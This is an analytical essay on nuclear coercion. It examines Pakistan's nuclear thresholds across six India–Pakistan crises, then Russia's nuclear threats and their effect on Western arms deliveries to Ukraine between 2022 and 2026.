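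The fullest official account of Pakistan's red lines comes from Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who ran the arsenal for nearly fourteen years and still advises the National Command Authority, the body that controls it. In January 2002 he told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan would use the weapons only "if the very existence of Pakistan as a state is at stake". He named four thresholds, according to Yusuf and Zeb (2026) in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*. India would cross them by conquering a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroying a large part of its army or air force, strangling its economy, or destabilising it from within.

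The last two are hard to define, which may be intentional. In May 2025, after India suspended the treaty that divides the Indus basin's rivers, Kidwai reminded India of the third. "Pakistan will never permit economic strangulation," he said in a speech published as ISSI's *The Future of Deterrence and Emerging Challenges* (2025), describing possible responses ranging from dialogue "to the ultimate".

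All four thresholds describe disasters, so a smaller attack could stay below them. After the crisis of 2001–02, Indian strategists discussed a plan known as Cold Start, in which brigade-sized forces would cross the border within days, make shallow attacks and stop before Pakistan had reason to use nuclear weapons. Indian officials said the government had not adopted the plan.

Pakistan nevertheless developed an answer to it, the Nasr, a missile with a range of 60 to 70 kilometres. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kidwai said that the Nasr, together with longer-range missiles, allowed Pakistan to deter India "at all levels of the threat spectrum". Under this policy, which Pakistan calls full-spectrum deterrence, it has nuclear options for everything from a limited incursion to an all-out attack. USI of India's *Pakistan Nuclear Rhetoric* discusses a 2023 speech in which Kidwai described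 weapons with ranges from zero to 2,750 kilometres. The longest of those ranges is enough to reach India's most distant island bases.

Pakistani officials differ over what to call the Nasr missile. Kazmi (2026) says in *Denying Space for War in South Asia* that Pakistan never described it as a tactical nuclear weapon, because nothing about nuclear weapons is tactical. Yet *Dawn* reports that Kidwai called Pakistan's tactical nuclear weapons "weapons of peace".

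Pakistan would find it hard to justify deliberately firing the Nasr at a shallow incursion. The warhead would probably explode on or near Pakistani soil. India's doctrine is to retaliate massively against any nuclear attack, however small, so Pakistan would be risking its cities to recover a few villages. The threat is more believable as brinkmanship. In a ground war, Pakistan might move short-range weapons towards the front, where it would face the same pressure to use them before losing them that NATO faced in West Germany.

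### Why fear of nuclear war can make smaller violence safer

Under mutual assured destruction, neither state should want a conflict to become nuclear. Each may then feel safer starting a small fight, because it expects the other to stop well short of nuclear war. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox. *Threading the Needle* explains that the shared danger seems to limit escalation, so the side that loses a limited battle may accept the loss.

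The formula for critical risk shows how the same arsenal can prevent an invasion but not an air strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that India values a punitive air strike at 5, conquering a large part of Pakistan at 50 and nuclear war at −1,000. The highest risk of nuclear war worth running is then about 0.5 percent for the strike and about 5 percent for the conquest. If the strike carries a 0.1 percent risk and the invasion a 20 percent risk, India should launch the strike but not invade.

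Pakistan uses full-spectrum deterrence to try to raise the risk that a small attack will lead to nuclear use. In this example, it would only have to raise that risk to 1 percent to deter the strike. But India has to believe the risk has risen, and each strike that passes without nuclear use gives it reason to doubt that.

Both countries can exploit the paradox. Indian officials say that Pakistan supports militants because its nuclear weapons protect it from a full-scale Indian response. Kidwai, in turn, argues that Pakistan's weapons ruled out a large conventional war, so India turned to other means, including support for terrorism in western Pakistan. India denies supporting terrorism there.

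### Six crises compared

| Crisis | India's deepest military action | Main forces | What India refrained from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Fighting on its own side of the line in Kashmir | Infantry, artillery, aircraft | Crossing the line, even by air |
| 2001–02 | Artillery fire across the line | About 800,000 mobilised troops | Raids and a ground attack |
| Mumbai, 2008 | None | Air force on alert | Any attack |
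| Uri, 2016 | Shallow overnight raids across the line | Five special forces teams | Air strikes, and action outside Kashmir |
| Pulwama, 2019 | Bombing near Balakot, outside Kashmir | Twelve fighter aircraft | Hitting military targets; firing the missiles it had readied |
| May 2025 | Strikes across much of Pakistan, including on airfields | Cruise missiles, drones, guided bombs, artillery | A ground invasion, naval attacks, and sending crewed aircraft into Pakistani airspace |

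In 1999 Pakistan tried to change the status quo by sending soldiers to occupy mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. The positions overlooked the road that supplies Indian forces in Ladakh. The former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, argues that Pakistan expected its nuclear weapons to give it immunity. On 30 May, after India had lost two aircraft and a helicopter, Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would use "any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory. A spokesman soon denied that this meant nuclear weapons.

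India kept attacking uphill. In July President Bill Clinton refused to help Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, and told him to withdraw the troops. Pakistan's nuclear weapons had not protected the land it seized, but India had accepted a harder fight to avoid crossing the Line of Control. India's army chief recalled that the nuclear factor never came up in meetings, which suggests that other motives mattered too. Staying on its own side won India international support, and even China advised a return to the earlier positions.

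### India's failed attempt at compellence, 2001–02

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed two groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammad. It sent its army to the border and demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 suspects and end its support for militants.

India's reserve formations needed more than a month to deploy. Pakistan's forces had shorter distances to cover and were ready sooner. On 12 January 2002 the Pakistani president, General Pervez Musharraf, condemned the attack and banned five militant groups, including the two that India had named. Pakistani authorities detained more than 800 people. India called off a commando operation it had planned for that month.

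The danger returned on 14 May, when militants killed more than thirty people, including members of soldiers' families, at Kaluchak in Indian-administered Kashmir. Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile over four days. In June Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, got Musharraf to pledge to "permanently" stop militants from crossing the line. Sood reports that infiltration and firing across the line had fallen by 90 percent by late June. India began withdrawing its troops in October.

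India had therefore gained something, but much less than it had demanded. The militant groups survived, and Lashkar-e-Taiba attacked Mumbai six years later. India spent about $1.5 billion on the mobilisation and suffered 798 casualties. Compliance was hard to check, as Schelling had observed of such demands, and Pakistan could arrest people and release them later.

Pakistan's nuclear weapons explain part of the failure. Brajesh Mishra, India's national security adviser at the time, later said that officials were fairly certain Pakistan would threaten nuclear use if Indian troops crossed the border. He thought actual use "uncertain, perhaps doubtful", but expected an all-out war. His account is better evidence than the absence of an invasion because he took part in the decision. It also shows that India feared a long conventional war as well as a nuclear one.

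Pakistan's public signals were inconsistent. Kidwai's red lines implied that it would use nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances. Yet in December 2002, after the danger had passed, Musharraf said that if Indian troops had moved a single step across the border, "it would not be a conventional war". Yusuf and Zeb regard much of this talk as noise. They find no public evidence that Pakistan took any of the steps needed to prepare its weapons for use. They think Pakistan was mainly addressing the United States, which needed Pakistani troops on the Afghan border and did not want them moved to face India.

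India's own nuclear arsenal did not visibly help it get Pakistan to act against militants. In December 2001 India's defence minister, George Fernandes, said that India could survive a nuclear strike and hit back, after which "Pakistan would be finished". That threat may have discouraged Pakistan from using nuclear weapons, but a nuclear strike was not a believable punishment for failing to arrest militants.

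### From restraint to air strikes, 2008 to 2019

In November 2008 ten Lashkar-e-Taiba gunmen killed 174 people in Mumbai, including 26 foreigners. India asked Pakistan to extradite forty men and dismantle the group, but did not attack or mobilise. Mahmud Durrani, then Pakistan's national security adviser, recalled that Pakistani leaders had put the chance of Indian military action at 50 to 60 percent, and Pakistan prepared to retaliate with conventional weapons.

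Indian officials have disagreed about why they held back. Some told Sood that the danger of Pakistani first use had deterred them. Others said India could not hit the group's leaders without killing bystanders, and these officials expected to achieve more by having the United States press Pakistan. Pakistan detained several of the leaders, but the investigation later stalled.

The next government, under Narendra Modi, wanted to look tougher. In September 2016 militants killed 19 soldiers at an army camp in Uri. Ten days later Indian teams crossed the Line of Control along a front of more than 150 kilometres, attacked places where militants were gathering, and returned before dawn. Both armies had made secret raids before, but this time India announced the raid and said it was over. Pakistan denied that any raid had taken place, so it did not have to retaliate.

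In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama. Indian aircraft then bombed what India called a Jaish-e-Mohammad training camp near Balakot, in India's first strike on Pakistan outside Kashmir since the 1971 war. The aircraft stayed in Pakistani airspace for about four minutes, and India stressed that the target was not military. Yusuf and Zeb say that satellite images showed little damage except to some vegetation.

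Pakistan sent aircraft the next day. According to Yusuf and Zeb, the pilots deliberately dropped their weapons about 500 yards from Indian military targets. Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. India then prepared to fire missiles, and Pakistan publicised a meeting of its National Command Authority. The American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, later wrote that it took several hours to convince each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

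Pakistan released the pilot two days after capturing him. Modi presented this as a victory for Indian threats, while Pakistan called it a gesture of peace. The missile threat may well have hurried the decision. But Pakistan had already retaliated and had little to gain by keeping the pilot, so this demand was easier to meet than India's demand in 2001–02 that Pakistan abandon a policy its army valued.

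### The four days of May 2025

Gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty the next day. Early on 7 May, India struck nine places it described as terrorist sites. The most detailed early account, Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), reports that seven were in or near Kashmir. The other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were in the Pakistani heartland of Punjab and had long-standing links to Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammad. Many had thought them too sensitive for India to hit.

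India attacked no Pakistani military sites that night and told Pakistan that it considered the operation finished. This restraint may have led to Indian aircraft losses, because pilots flew without first suppressing Pakistan's air defences. Clary finds evidence that Pakistan shot down up to four aircraft, fewer than the six it claimed. Pakistan's leaders apparently did not think these losses were enough to discourage another attack.

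Over the next two nights both sides used drones, and India began to attack Pakistani air defences. The heaviest fighting came on the night of 9–10 May. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time, and India hit nine airfields across the length of Pakistan. One was Nur Khan, which BusinessWorld places just over a mile from the organisation responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. Pakistan's foreign minister said this strike left Pakistan no choice but to retaliate. The two sides disagree about who escalated first that night.

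A ceasefire began on the afternoon of 10 May, with fewer than 200 people dead. The armies had exchanged heavy fire in Kashmir but had not tried to take territory, and the navies had not fought. According to War on the Rocks, Pakistan also held back its Babur cruise missile because it can carry a nuclear warhead, and India might have mistaken its launch for the start of a nuclear attack.

There was very little nuclear signalling. Yusuf and Zeb write that Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, called a meeting of the National Command Authority and then cancelled it, but the defence minister denied that any meeting had taken place. American officials became alarmed on 9 May, before the heaviest strikes, because of intelligence they have not made public. Clary thinks they may have seen preparations to launch missiles or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces.

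### Did deterrence hold?

Pakistani analysts say that Pakistan's nuclear deterrent worked. *Stability under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026) argues that the weapons prevented a general war, as Pakistan had built them to do. Kidwai goes further. He points out that India did not use its Cold Start plan in 2019 or 2025, and suggests that the plan has had "a formal decent burial or perhaps a cremation". In September 2025 he called Pakistan's deterrence "unshaken", according to APP's *Pakistan's strategic deterrence remained effective during May 2025 conflict*.

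Indian officials draw a different conclusion. On 12 May 2025 Modi said that India would answer any terrorist attack with force, would not give in to "nuclear blackmail", and would treat governments that sponsor terrorists like the terrorists. IANS's *'We will not bow to nuclear blackmail'* (2026) reports that an Indian diplomat, Anmol Sher Bedi, repeated the point at the United Nations in October 2026. But Bedi also called India's strikes "measured, targeted, and designed to be non-escalatory". India would have had less need to design them that way if it had thought Pakistan's threat was empty.

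India did not cross any of Kidwai's four thresholds. It took no territory, and it damaged airfields but did not come close to destroying a large part of Pakistan's air force. It came closest to a threshold when it suspended the Indus treaty, but the suspension does not by itself cut off Pakistan's water. India therefore never tested Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons when its existence is in danger, and did not show that threat to be a bluff.

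The broader claim for full-spectrum deterrence held up less well. Kidwai had said that it would protect Pakistani territory "from any form of aggression", but India attacked that territory in 2019 and again, much more heavily, in 2025. Akhtar accepts that nuclear weapons do not automatically deter limited strikes, and argues that Pakistan needs stronger conventional forces to deter them. In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles. It would have had less reason to do so if it had expected the Nasr to deter Indian missile strikes.

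The Nasr's role in preventing a ground attack is also doubtful. India did not invade in 1999, 2002 or 2008, before Pakistan had tested the missile, so the Nasr is not needed to explain why India did not invade in 2019 and 2025. The missile may have discouraged India from developing Cold Start further, but Indian officials say they never adopted Cold Start. They may be concealing a plan they abandoned, or they may never have had much of a plan.

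India's success was limited too. It has shown that it can punish Pakistan despite the nuclear danger, but not that doing so stops militant attacks. Militants attacked in 2019, after India's 2016 raids, and again in 2025, after India had bombed Balakot. Sood, who is sympathetic to India's position, concludes that the strikes have not changed Pakistan's reliance on militant groups and mainly satisfy Indian public opinion.

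### Does each crisis start higher than the last?

Clary expects crises between India and Pakistan to keep growing more severe. India's initial response grew from a set of short raids in 2016 to one air strike in 2019 and nine strikes in 2025. Modi's promises make a smaller response next time politically awkward. Pakistani leaders have promised to answer any attack with a somewhat larger one, so both governments have given themselves less room to stop early.

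Three cases are weak evidence of a trend. Between 2019 and 2025 India bought weapons that let it strike from a distance, and the attack at Pahalgam killed civilians rather than soldiers or police. Some changes also ran against the trend. Indian aircraft entered Pakistani airspace in 2019 but not in 2025, and open nuclear threats have become rarer since 2002. Clary thinks the losses of 2025 may make both sides more cautious for a while.

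The risk that Pakistan might misread an attack is a stronger reason for concern than the trend itself. India says it hit a command centre at Nur Khan, but Pakistan could have seen the strike as the start of an attack on its nuclear command. The more targets India hits, and the deeper inside Pakistan they are, the more often Pakistan will have to guess at India's intentions. In the earlier example, India could justify a strike with a risk of one in 1,000, but not a larger strike that was worth only twice as much and carried a risk of one in 50.

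### Other reasons for Indian restraint

India and Pakistan fought three wars in the 51 years before the tests of 1998 and, if Kargil does not count, none in the 28 years since. This is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it looks, because if wars had kept breaking out at random at the earlier rate, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance of 28 years without one. The two countries had also avoided war for 26 years before the tests, although both had nuclear programmes for much of that time.

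India's conventional advantage is smaller than the size of its army suggests. India has to keep large forces on its border with China, and in 2002 it lost any advantage of surprise. Sood writes that military professionals on both sides know that neither can change the territorial status quo in Kashmir with its current forces. In 2025 India lost several aircraft on the first night of the conflict, which gave it another reason for caution. Pakistan might therefore have deterred an invasion with conventional forces alone, though India would have had less to fear from a long war if Pakistan had no nuclear weapons.

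American pressure mattered in most of the crises. It helped bring Pakistani concessions in 2002 and 2008, which India could present as gains from its restraint, and it helped both sides stop in 2019 and 2025. But the United States intervened partly because it feared nuclear war, so its mediation is in part an effect of the weapons. Kidwai counts this mediation as one of the weapons' two main benefits, alongside deterring a large war. It is unreliable, however. In 2016 the United States did little to restrain India, and on 8 May 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance called the fighting "fundamentally none of our business".

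India's aims since 2016 have also been limited to punishing militants, satisfying voters and discouraging further attacks, none of which required it to conquer Pakistan. Nuclear weapons may have helped to keep these aims limited, but the crises do not show how much, because no Indian government is known to have wanted a full-scale invasion and then given it up for fear of nuclear war. The closest case is 2002, when India had troops ready and Mishra and his colleagues expected a nuclear threat if they attacked. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) adds that each side has usually trusted the other not to force it into a humiliating defeat. That trust rests partly on a shared fear of nuclear war.

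Pakistan's nuclear weapons probably made India more reluctant to invade, especially in 2002, and influenced which targets it chose later. They did not prevent limited strikes once India had the means and political will to carry them out.

### Changes since the ceasefire

By late November 2026, India and Pakistan had not fought another conflict on the scale of May 2025. India kept its no-first-use pledge, and Pakistan still had not made one. The important changes were in who controlled the weapons and how quickly the two countries could use them.

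In November 2025 Pakistan amended its constitution to make the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, Chief of Defence Forces as well. It also created a National Strategic Command, led by an army officer, to oversee the nuclear arsenal. *Op Sindoor shifted something in Pakistani nuclear command structure* (ThePrint, 2026), by two Indian analysts, argues that this weakens civilian oversight and makes early nuclear use more likely. The army already dominated nuclear decisions, so the practical change may be small. But weaker civilian oversight is still a reason to worry because, according to Sood, army generals launched the Kargil operation in 1999 without fully briefing the elected government.

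The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reported in 2026 that India had deployed 12 of its estimated 190 warheads, the first time the institute had listed any Indian warheads as deployed. In *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia*, Akram (2026), a former Pakistani ambassador, explains that this means fitting warheads to missiles or other delivery systems, and calls it a dangerous step. Yusuf and Zeb had argued that past crises stayed far from nuclear use partly because both countries would have needed several visible steps to get their weapons ready. Deployed warheads remove some of those steps, which leaves outside mediators less time to intervene.

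Officials on both sides still expect trouble. Munir Akram, another former Pakistani ambassador, warned in Geo News' *War is not an option* (2026) that India was creating conditions that could trigger another conflict. A week later, *Pakistan Army's domestic troubles may push it into a misadventure against India* (Nanjappa, 2026) quoted an Indian intelligence official who acknowledged a lull in militant violence in Kashmir but suspected that the Pakistani army had ordered it for its own reasons.

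## Russian nuclear threats and Western arms for Ukraine

Pakistan makes nuclear threats to prevent an attack on itself. Russia has made them since February 2022 to limit the help that other countries give to Ukraine, which Russia invaded. It mainly threatens NATO members, three of which have their own nuclear weapons.

Russia had three main aims in making nuclear threats. It wanted to keep NATO forces out of the war, which is deterrence. It also wanted Western governments to stop arming Ukraine, which is closer to compellence because they had begun deliveries before the invasion. Finally, it wanted to prevent or delay the supply of particular weapons, such as long-range missiles, and their use against Russian territory. A government could keep supplying arms but withhold one type of missile for fear of Russia's reaction, so the threats could fail at the second aim and partly succeed at the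 third.

### Signals and decisions, 2022–26

The table below lists the main Russian signals alongside Western decisions. ATACMS is an American ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres, and Storm Shadow is an Anglo-French cruise missile with a range of about 250 kilometres. New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material.

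| Date | Russian signal | Western decisions at about that time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Putin's warning to outsiders; "high combat alert" for nuclear forces | NATO members kept sending arms but refused to enforce a no-fly zone | The United States approved rocket artillery in May |
| September–October 2022 | "Red line" over longer-range missiles; pledge to defend annexed land; claims about a Ukrainian dirty bomb | The United States withheld ATACMS but sent other arms | Ukraine retook the city of Kherson in November |
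| February–March 2023 | Suspension of New START; plan to base nuclear weapons in Belarus | Germany and the United States had just approved tanks; Britain had promised long-range missiles | Britain delivered Storm Shadow in May |
| July 2023 | Warning that Russia would treat F-16 fighters as a nuclear threat | The United States let allies transfer F-16s in August | Ukraine was flying F-16s by August 2024 |
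| May 2024 | Exercises with short-range nuclear weapons | The United States allowed limited strikes inside Russia | Ukraine hit targets near the border |
| September–November 2024 | Looser nuclear doctrine | The United States allowed ATACMS strikes inside Russia | Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Dnipro without a nuclear warhead |
| October 2025 | Nuclear exercise; tests of two nuclear-powered weapons | President Trump had just declined to send Tomahawk cruise missiles | Ukraine fired ATACMS into Russia again in November |
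| May 2026 | Exercise in Belarus with mock deliveries of nuclear warheads | Britain released data in August so that Ukraine could build Storm Shadow | Britain promised more of the missiles in December |
| September–November 2026 | Nuclear warning over Kaliningrad; claim that Ukraine and NATO had already passed Russia's threshold | NATO confirmed its annual nuclear exercise | Russia had not used nuclear weapons by early December |

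Russia did not use a nuclear weapon after any of these Western steps. A signal and a decision can fall close together without one causing the other. Trump turned down Ukraine's request for Tomahawks on 17 October 2025, four days before Russia tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and eleven days before it tested the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. The tests therefore cannot explain the refusal, though Putin had spoken to Trump by phone the day before he refused.

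### What the CSIS database found about timing

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, collected Russian nuclear signals and Western responses from the first 18 months of the war. The collection includes nearly 450 public statements, policy announcements and military developments, according to the same team's later brief, *The Long Shadow*. *Deter and Divide* (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, 2023) presents the results and divides the period into three phases.

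From February to July 2022 Russia mainly warned NATO not to intervene. Russian officials often cited their nuclear doctrine, sometimes to deny that they would use nuclear weapons and sometimes to hint that they might. In March the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia would use them only if the state's existence were in danger. He then reminded his audience of Putin's warning to outsiders and added that everyone understood what it meant.

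The second phase, from August to October, began quietly, with Russian leaders repeating during a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that nobody could win a nuclear war. Russia then blocked the conference's final document, the only one of 191 states to do so. In September Ukrainian troops broke through in the north-east and pressed forward in the south, and Russia resumed its threats. On 23 October Russia's defence minister and its most senior general began telephoning their American and British counterparts to say that Ukraine was preparing a dirty bomb. Western officials feared that Russia was inventing a pretext for using a nuclear weapon. The campaign stopped within a week.

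Between November 2022 and July 2023, Russian officials made threats about more things, including depleted uranium ammunition, F-16s and attacks on Crimea, but with less urgency. They reacted mildly when NATO members sent new kinds of weapons and when Ukraine struck deep inside Russia.

CSIS concluded that Russia escalated its nuclear signals when it was losing ground. This fits autumn 2022 well, but the pattern depends heavily on that one peak. Russia's retreat from Kyiv in March 2022 was also a serious setback, and it brought no comparable surge. Russia also faced foreign pressure in the autumn. India's defence minister warned his Russian counterpart against nuclear use on 26 October, and the United States had threatened severe consequences. CSIS does not say which of these influences did most to calm the rhetoric.

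The finding also does not show how seriously to take the threats. A government that is losing has more reason to consider nuclear weapons, but also more reason to bluff, because it has fewer other ways to influence its opponents. Military preparations would help to distinguish a serious threat from a bluff, and Russia made few. After Putin announced the alert in February 2022, the Russian defence ministry reported extra staff at command posts, but American officials saw no "muscle movements" in the nuclear forces. The Soviet Union had made much more visible preparations during its 1969 dispute with China.

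### Keeping NATO forces out

In December 2021, eleven weeks before Putin's warning, President Joe Biden ruled out sending American troops to fight for Ukraine. NATO's armies have not joined the war, which looks like Russia's clearest success, but as CSIS points out, the threat may have deterred NATO from something it never intended to do.

Russia's nuclear weapons probably still made Western leaders more cautious. Shortly before the invasion, Biden said that if Americans and Russians started shooting at each other, it would be a world war. NATO gave a similar reason in March 2022 for refusing to shoot down Russian aircraft over Ukraine. Kuwait was not a treaty ally either, but the United States fought for it in 1991 against Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. The comparison is rough, because the United States also had oil supplies and other friendly states in the region to protect.

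This was an effect of having the weapons. It is much less clear how much Putin's speech and alert added. A similar sequence occurred in 2024. On 26 February President Emmanuel Macron of France declined to rule out sending Western troops to Ukraine. Germany, Poland, the United States and other allies rejected the idea within a day or so. Putin then warned on 29 February that intervention could lead to nuclear war and the destruction of civilisation.

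Russia has been cautious too. Many of the weapons for Ukraine travel through Poland, and Russia has not openly attacked the depots and railways there, although it has strong military reasons to. Russia and the West have avoided fighting each other directly while letting the war inside Ukraine grow. India and Pakistan have similarly kept their clashes below the level of general war.

Foreign troops are now an issue in the peace negotiations. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 23, 2026* (2026) reports that Russian officials still reject any settlement that would allow foreign troops to deploy to Ukraine or arms supplies to continue. Russia can press this demand without nuclear weapons by refusing to stop fighting.

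### Ending arms supplies

Russia's attempt to stop the supply of arms failed. In September 2022 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that American support for Ukraine risked a direct clash between the largest nuclear powers, "fraught with catastrophic consequences". The United States and its allies later sent tanks, fighter jets and long-range missiles. By the end of 2024 European donors had allocated about €132 billion in aid of all kinds and the United States about €114 billion, according to the Kiel Institute, a German research centre. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed lending Ukraine another €45 billion for 2027, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 192 · Pentagon faults Ukraine’s deep strikes, Berlin objects* (2026).

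American aid faltered mainly for reasons other than Russian nuclear threats. Republicans in the House of Representatives held up a package worth about $61 billion for months before it passed in April 2024, partly because of a dispute over the Mexican border. In March 2025 Trump suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week to push Ukraine towards negotiations. These interruptions reduced supplies more than any nuclear threat had.

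Nuclear weapons were badly suited to enforcing Russia's demand that the West stop arming Ukraine. A nuclear strike on Ukraine would not have stopped arms shipments leaving Poland by train, and a strike on Poland would have meant war with NATO. Reversing a public policy under threat would also have humiliated Western governments.

They also increased the aid in small steps, which CSIS describes as an attempt to support Ukraine without provoking Russia. The formula for critical risk shows why this made Russia's threats harder to believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arrival of one new type of weapon would do Russia 5 units of harm and nuclear war would do it 1,000. Russia could justify a risk of nuclear war of at most 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent, to prevent that weapon from arriving. If ten such weapons arrived together, the harm would be 50, and Russia could justify a risk of up to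 5 percent. If they arrive one at a time, each justifies a risk of only 0.5 percent, unless Russia sees it as the first of many and decides to make a stand early.

This method delayed Western arms for Ukraine. If fear of Russia was one reason for the delay, the nuclear threats had some effect even though they did not stop the arms.

### Delaying particular weapons

On 24 March 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly asked NATO for aircraft, tanks, rocket launchers and air defences. In the table, the wait for each of those weapons starts with that speech, and the waits for missiles and for permission to strike inside Russia start with later public requests. Ukraine may have asked earlier in private, so the true waits could be longer.

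| Weapon or permission | Public request | Wait for a decision | Further wait for arrival or first use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIMARS rocket artillery | March 2022 | 2 months | Under 1 month | 3 months |
| Leopard tanks | March 2022 | 10 months | 1 month | 11 months |
| Patriot air defences | March 2022 | 9 months | 4 months | 13 months |
| F-16 fighters | March 2022 | 14 months, until the United States backed training | 14 months | 28 months |
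| Storm Shadow missiles | July 2022 | 7 months | 3 months | 10 months |
| ATACMS missiles, short-range version | July 2022 | 14 months | 1 month | 15 months |
| Firing ATACMS into Russia | May 2024 | 6 months | 2 days | 6 months |

Fear of escalation may affect how long a government takes to decide, but it has little to do with how long pilots then need to train. On these figures, it could therefore explain at most about half of the delay to the F-16s, but almost all of the delay to ATACMS.

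American officials said openly that fear of escalation influenced them. In March 2022 the Pentagon rejected a Polish plan to pass MiG-29 fighters to Ukraine through an American base, because intelligence officials thought Russia might see the transfer as escalation. At the end of May Biden said the United States would not send "rocket systems that can strike into Russia". The launchers it approved the next day came with shorter-range rockets, and Ukraine had to promise not to fire them across the border. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that the Pentagon had secretly altered the launchers to stop them firing ATACMS missiles. That July Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States was withholding those missiles because it did not want to head towards a third world war.

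The United States was also cautious with its own forces. In March 2022 the Pentagon postponed a Minuteman III intercontinental missile test so that Russia would not misread it, and later cancelled the test. According to CSIS, Russia largely ignored the gesture and tested its own new intercontinental missile in April.

These statements are good evidence that American leaders feared a war with Russia and limited their aid because of that fear, but weaker evidence that particular threats worked. Sullivan gave his explanation on 22 July 2022, and Russia did not declare longer-range missiles a "red line" until September, when the United States had already ruled out sending them. Putin's speech and alert in February may have helped to create the original fear, but Russia's several thousand warheads would also have contributed to it.

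September 2024 offers better evidence that the threats worked, because this time the warning came before the decision. On 12 September Putin said that if NATO countries let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia, they would be at war with Russia. Biden met the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, the next day and did not announce permission. But Biden had been refusing it for months, so Putin may only have reinforced his reluctance. When the United States gave permission in November, officials cited the arrival of North Korean troops to fight for Russia.

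### Other reasons for the delays

Western officials had practical reasons for refusing Ukraine's requests for weapons. The Pentagon worried that it would run short of ATACMS, which the US Army was replacing with a newer missile. Pilots needed months to learn to fly the F-16, mechanics needed longer to train, and spending on the aircraft would have left less money for artillery shells. American officials considered the Abrams tank too difficult for Ukraine to maintain. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, was unwilling to send Leopard tanks unless the United States sent tanks too, and in January 2023 the two governments announced on the same day that they would send them.

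It is hard to know how far to believe these explanations, because a leader who fears Russia may prefer to talk about training, and one who wants to save money or missiles may prefer to talk about preventing a world war. Leaders also had to consider voters, many of whom told pollsters they were afraid of nuclear war.

Comparing weapons helps a little in separating fear of escalation from other causes of delay. Patriot batteries took two months longer to arrive than tanks. They protect cities from missiles and posed little threat to Russian territory, so they should have caused less fear of escalation. But they were scarce, expensive and complicated to operate, and these problems alone seem to have been enough to cause a wait of about a year.

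Fear seems to have affected some governments more than others. Britain and France delivered long-range cruise missiles in 2023, while Scholz refused to send Germany's similar Taurus missile until he left office. All three countries faced the same Russian threats. The United States also held back, although it has far more nuclear weapons than Britain or France, so Germany's lack of them may not explain its caution. The threats apparently worked best on leaders who were already cautious.

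Fear of Russia therefore probably delayed long-range missiles by months, and it had less effect on the other weapons. Those months helped Russia, which built deep fortifications before Ukraine's failed 2023 offensive and, according to American officials, had moved most of its bombers out of ATACMS range by September 2024. Nobody can say how much of the delay was due to Russia's nuclear threats, but delay can help a state fighting a long war even if the weapons eventually arrive.

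### The doctrine of November 2024

Russia's earlier doctrine made many of its threats hard to believe. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the existence of the state. The other conditions it listed for nuclear use were attacks on Russia's nuclear command system and a few situations involving ballistic missiles or weapons of mass destruction. Podvig (2026) argues in *The limits of nuclear threats* that nothing in the document provided for using nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Russian officials could say that the West wanted to inflict a strategic defeat on their country, but Russia could avoid any danger to its existence by withdrawing from Ukraine.

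In September 2022 Russia tried to get round this problem by annexing four Ukrainian regions that it only partly controlled. Putin promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and said, "This is not a bluff." Ukraine retook Kherson, the capital of one of those regions, six weeks after the annexation, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Hardly any government had recognised the annexation, so few believed that losing the city would endanger the Russian state.

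Putin announced a new version of the doctrine on 25 September 2024 and signed it on 19 November, two days after reports of the American decision on ATACMS. It lowered the stated threshold for nuclear use. Russia could now use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that created only a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. Lemon (2026), in *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War ‘Inching Closer’ With NATO*, notes that the revision also covered conventional aggression supported by a nuclear-armed country, which describes Ukraine and its Western suppliers. The doctrine also allowed a nuclear response to reports of a massed attack by aircraft, missiles or drones crossing Russia's border.

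Ukraine fired ATACMS into Russia on the day Putin signed the document and Storm Shadow missiles the day after. On 21 November Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with an Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear warheads but carried none in this attack. The launch was an expensive and conspicuous signal, but Russia warned the United States about half an hour beforehand so that nobody would mistake it for a nuclear attack.

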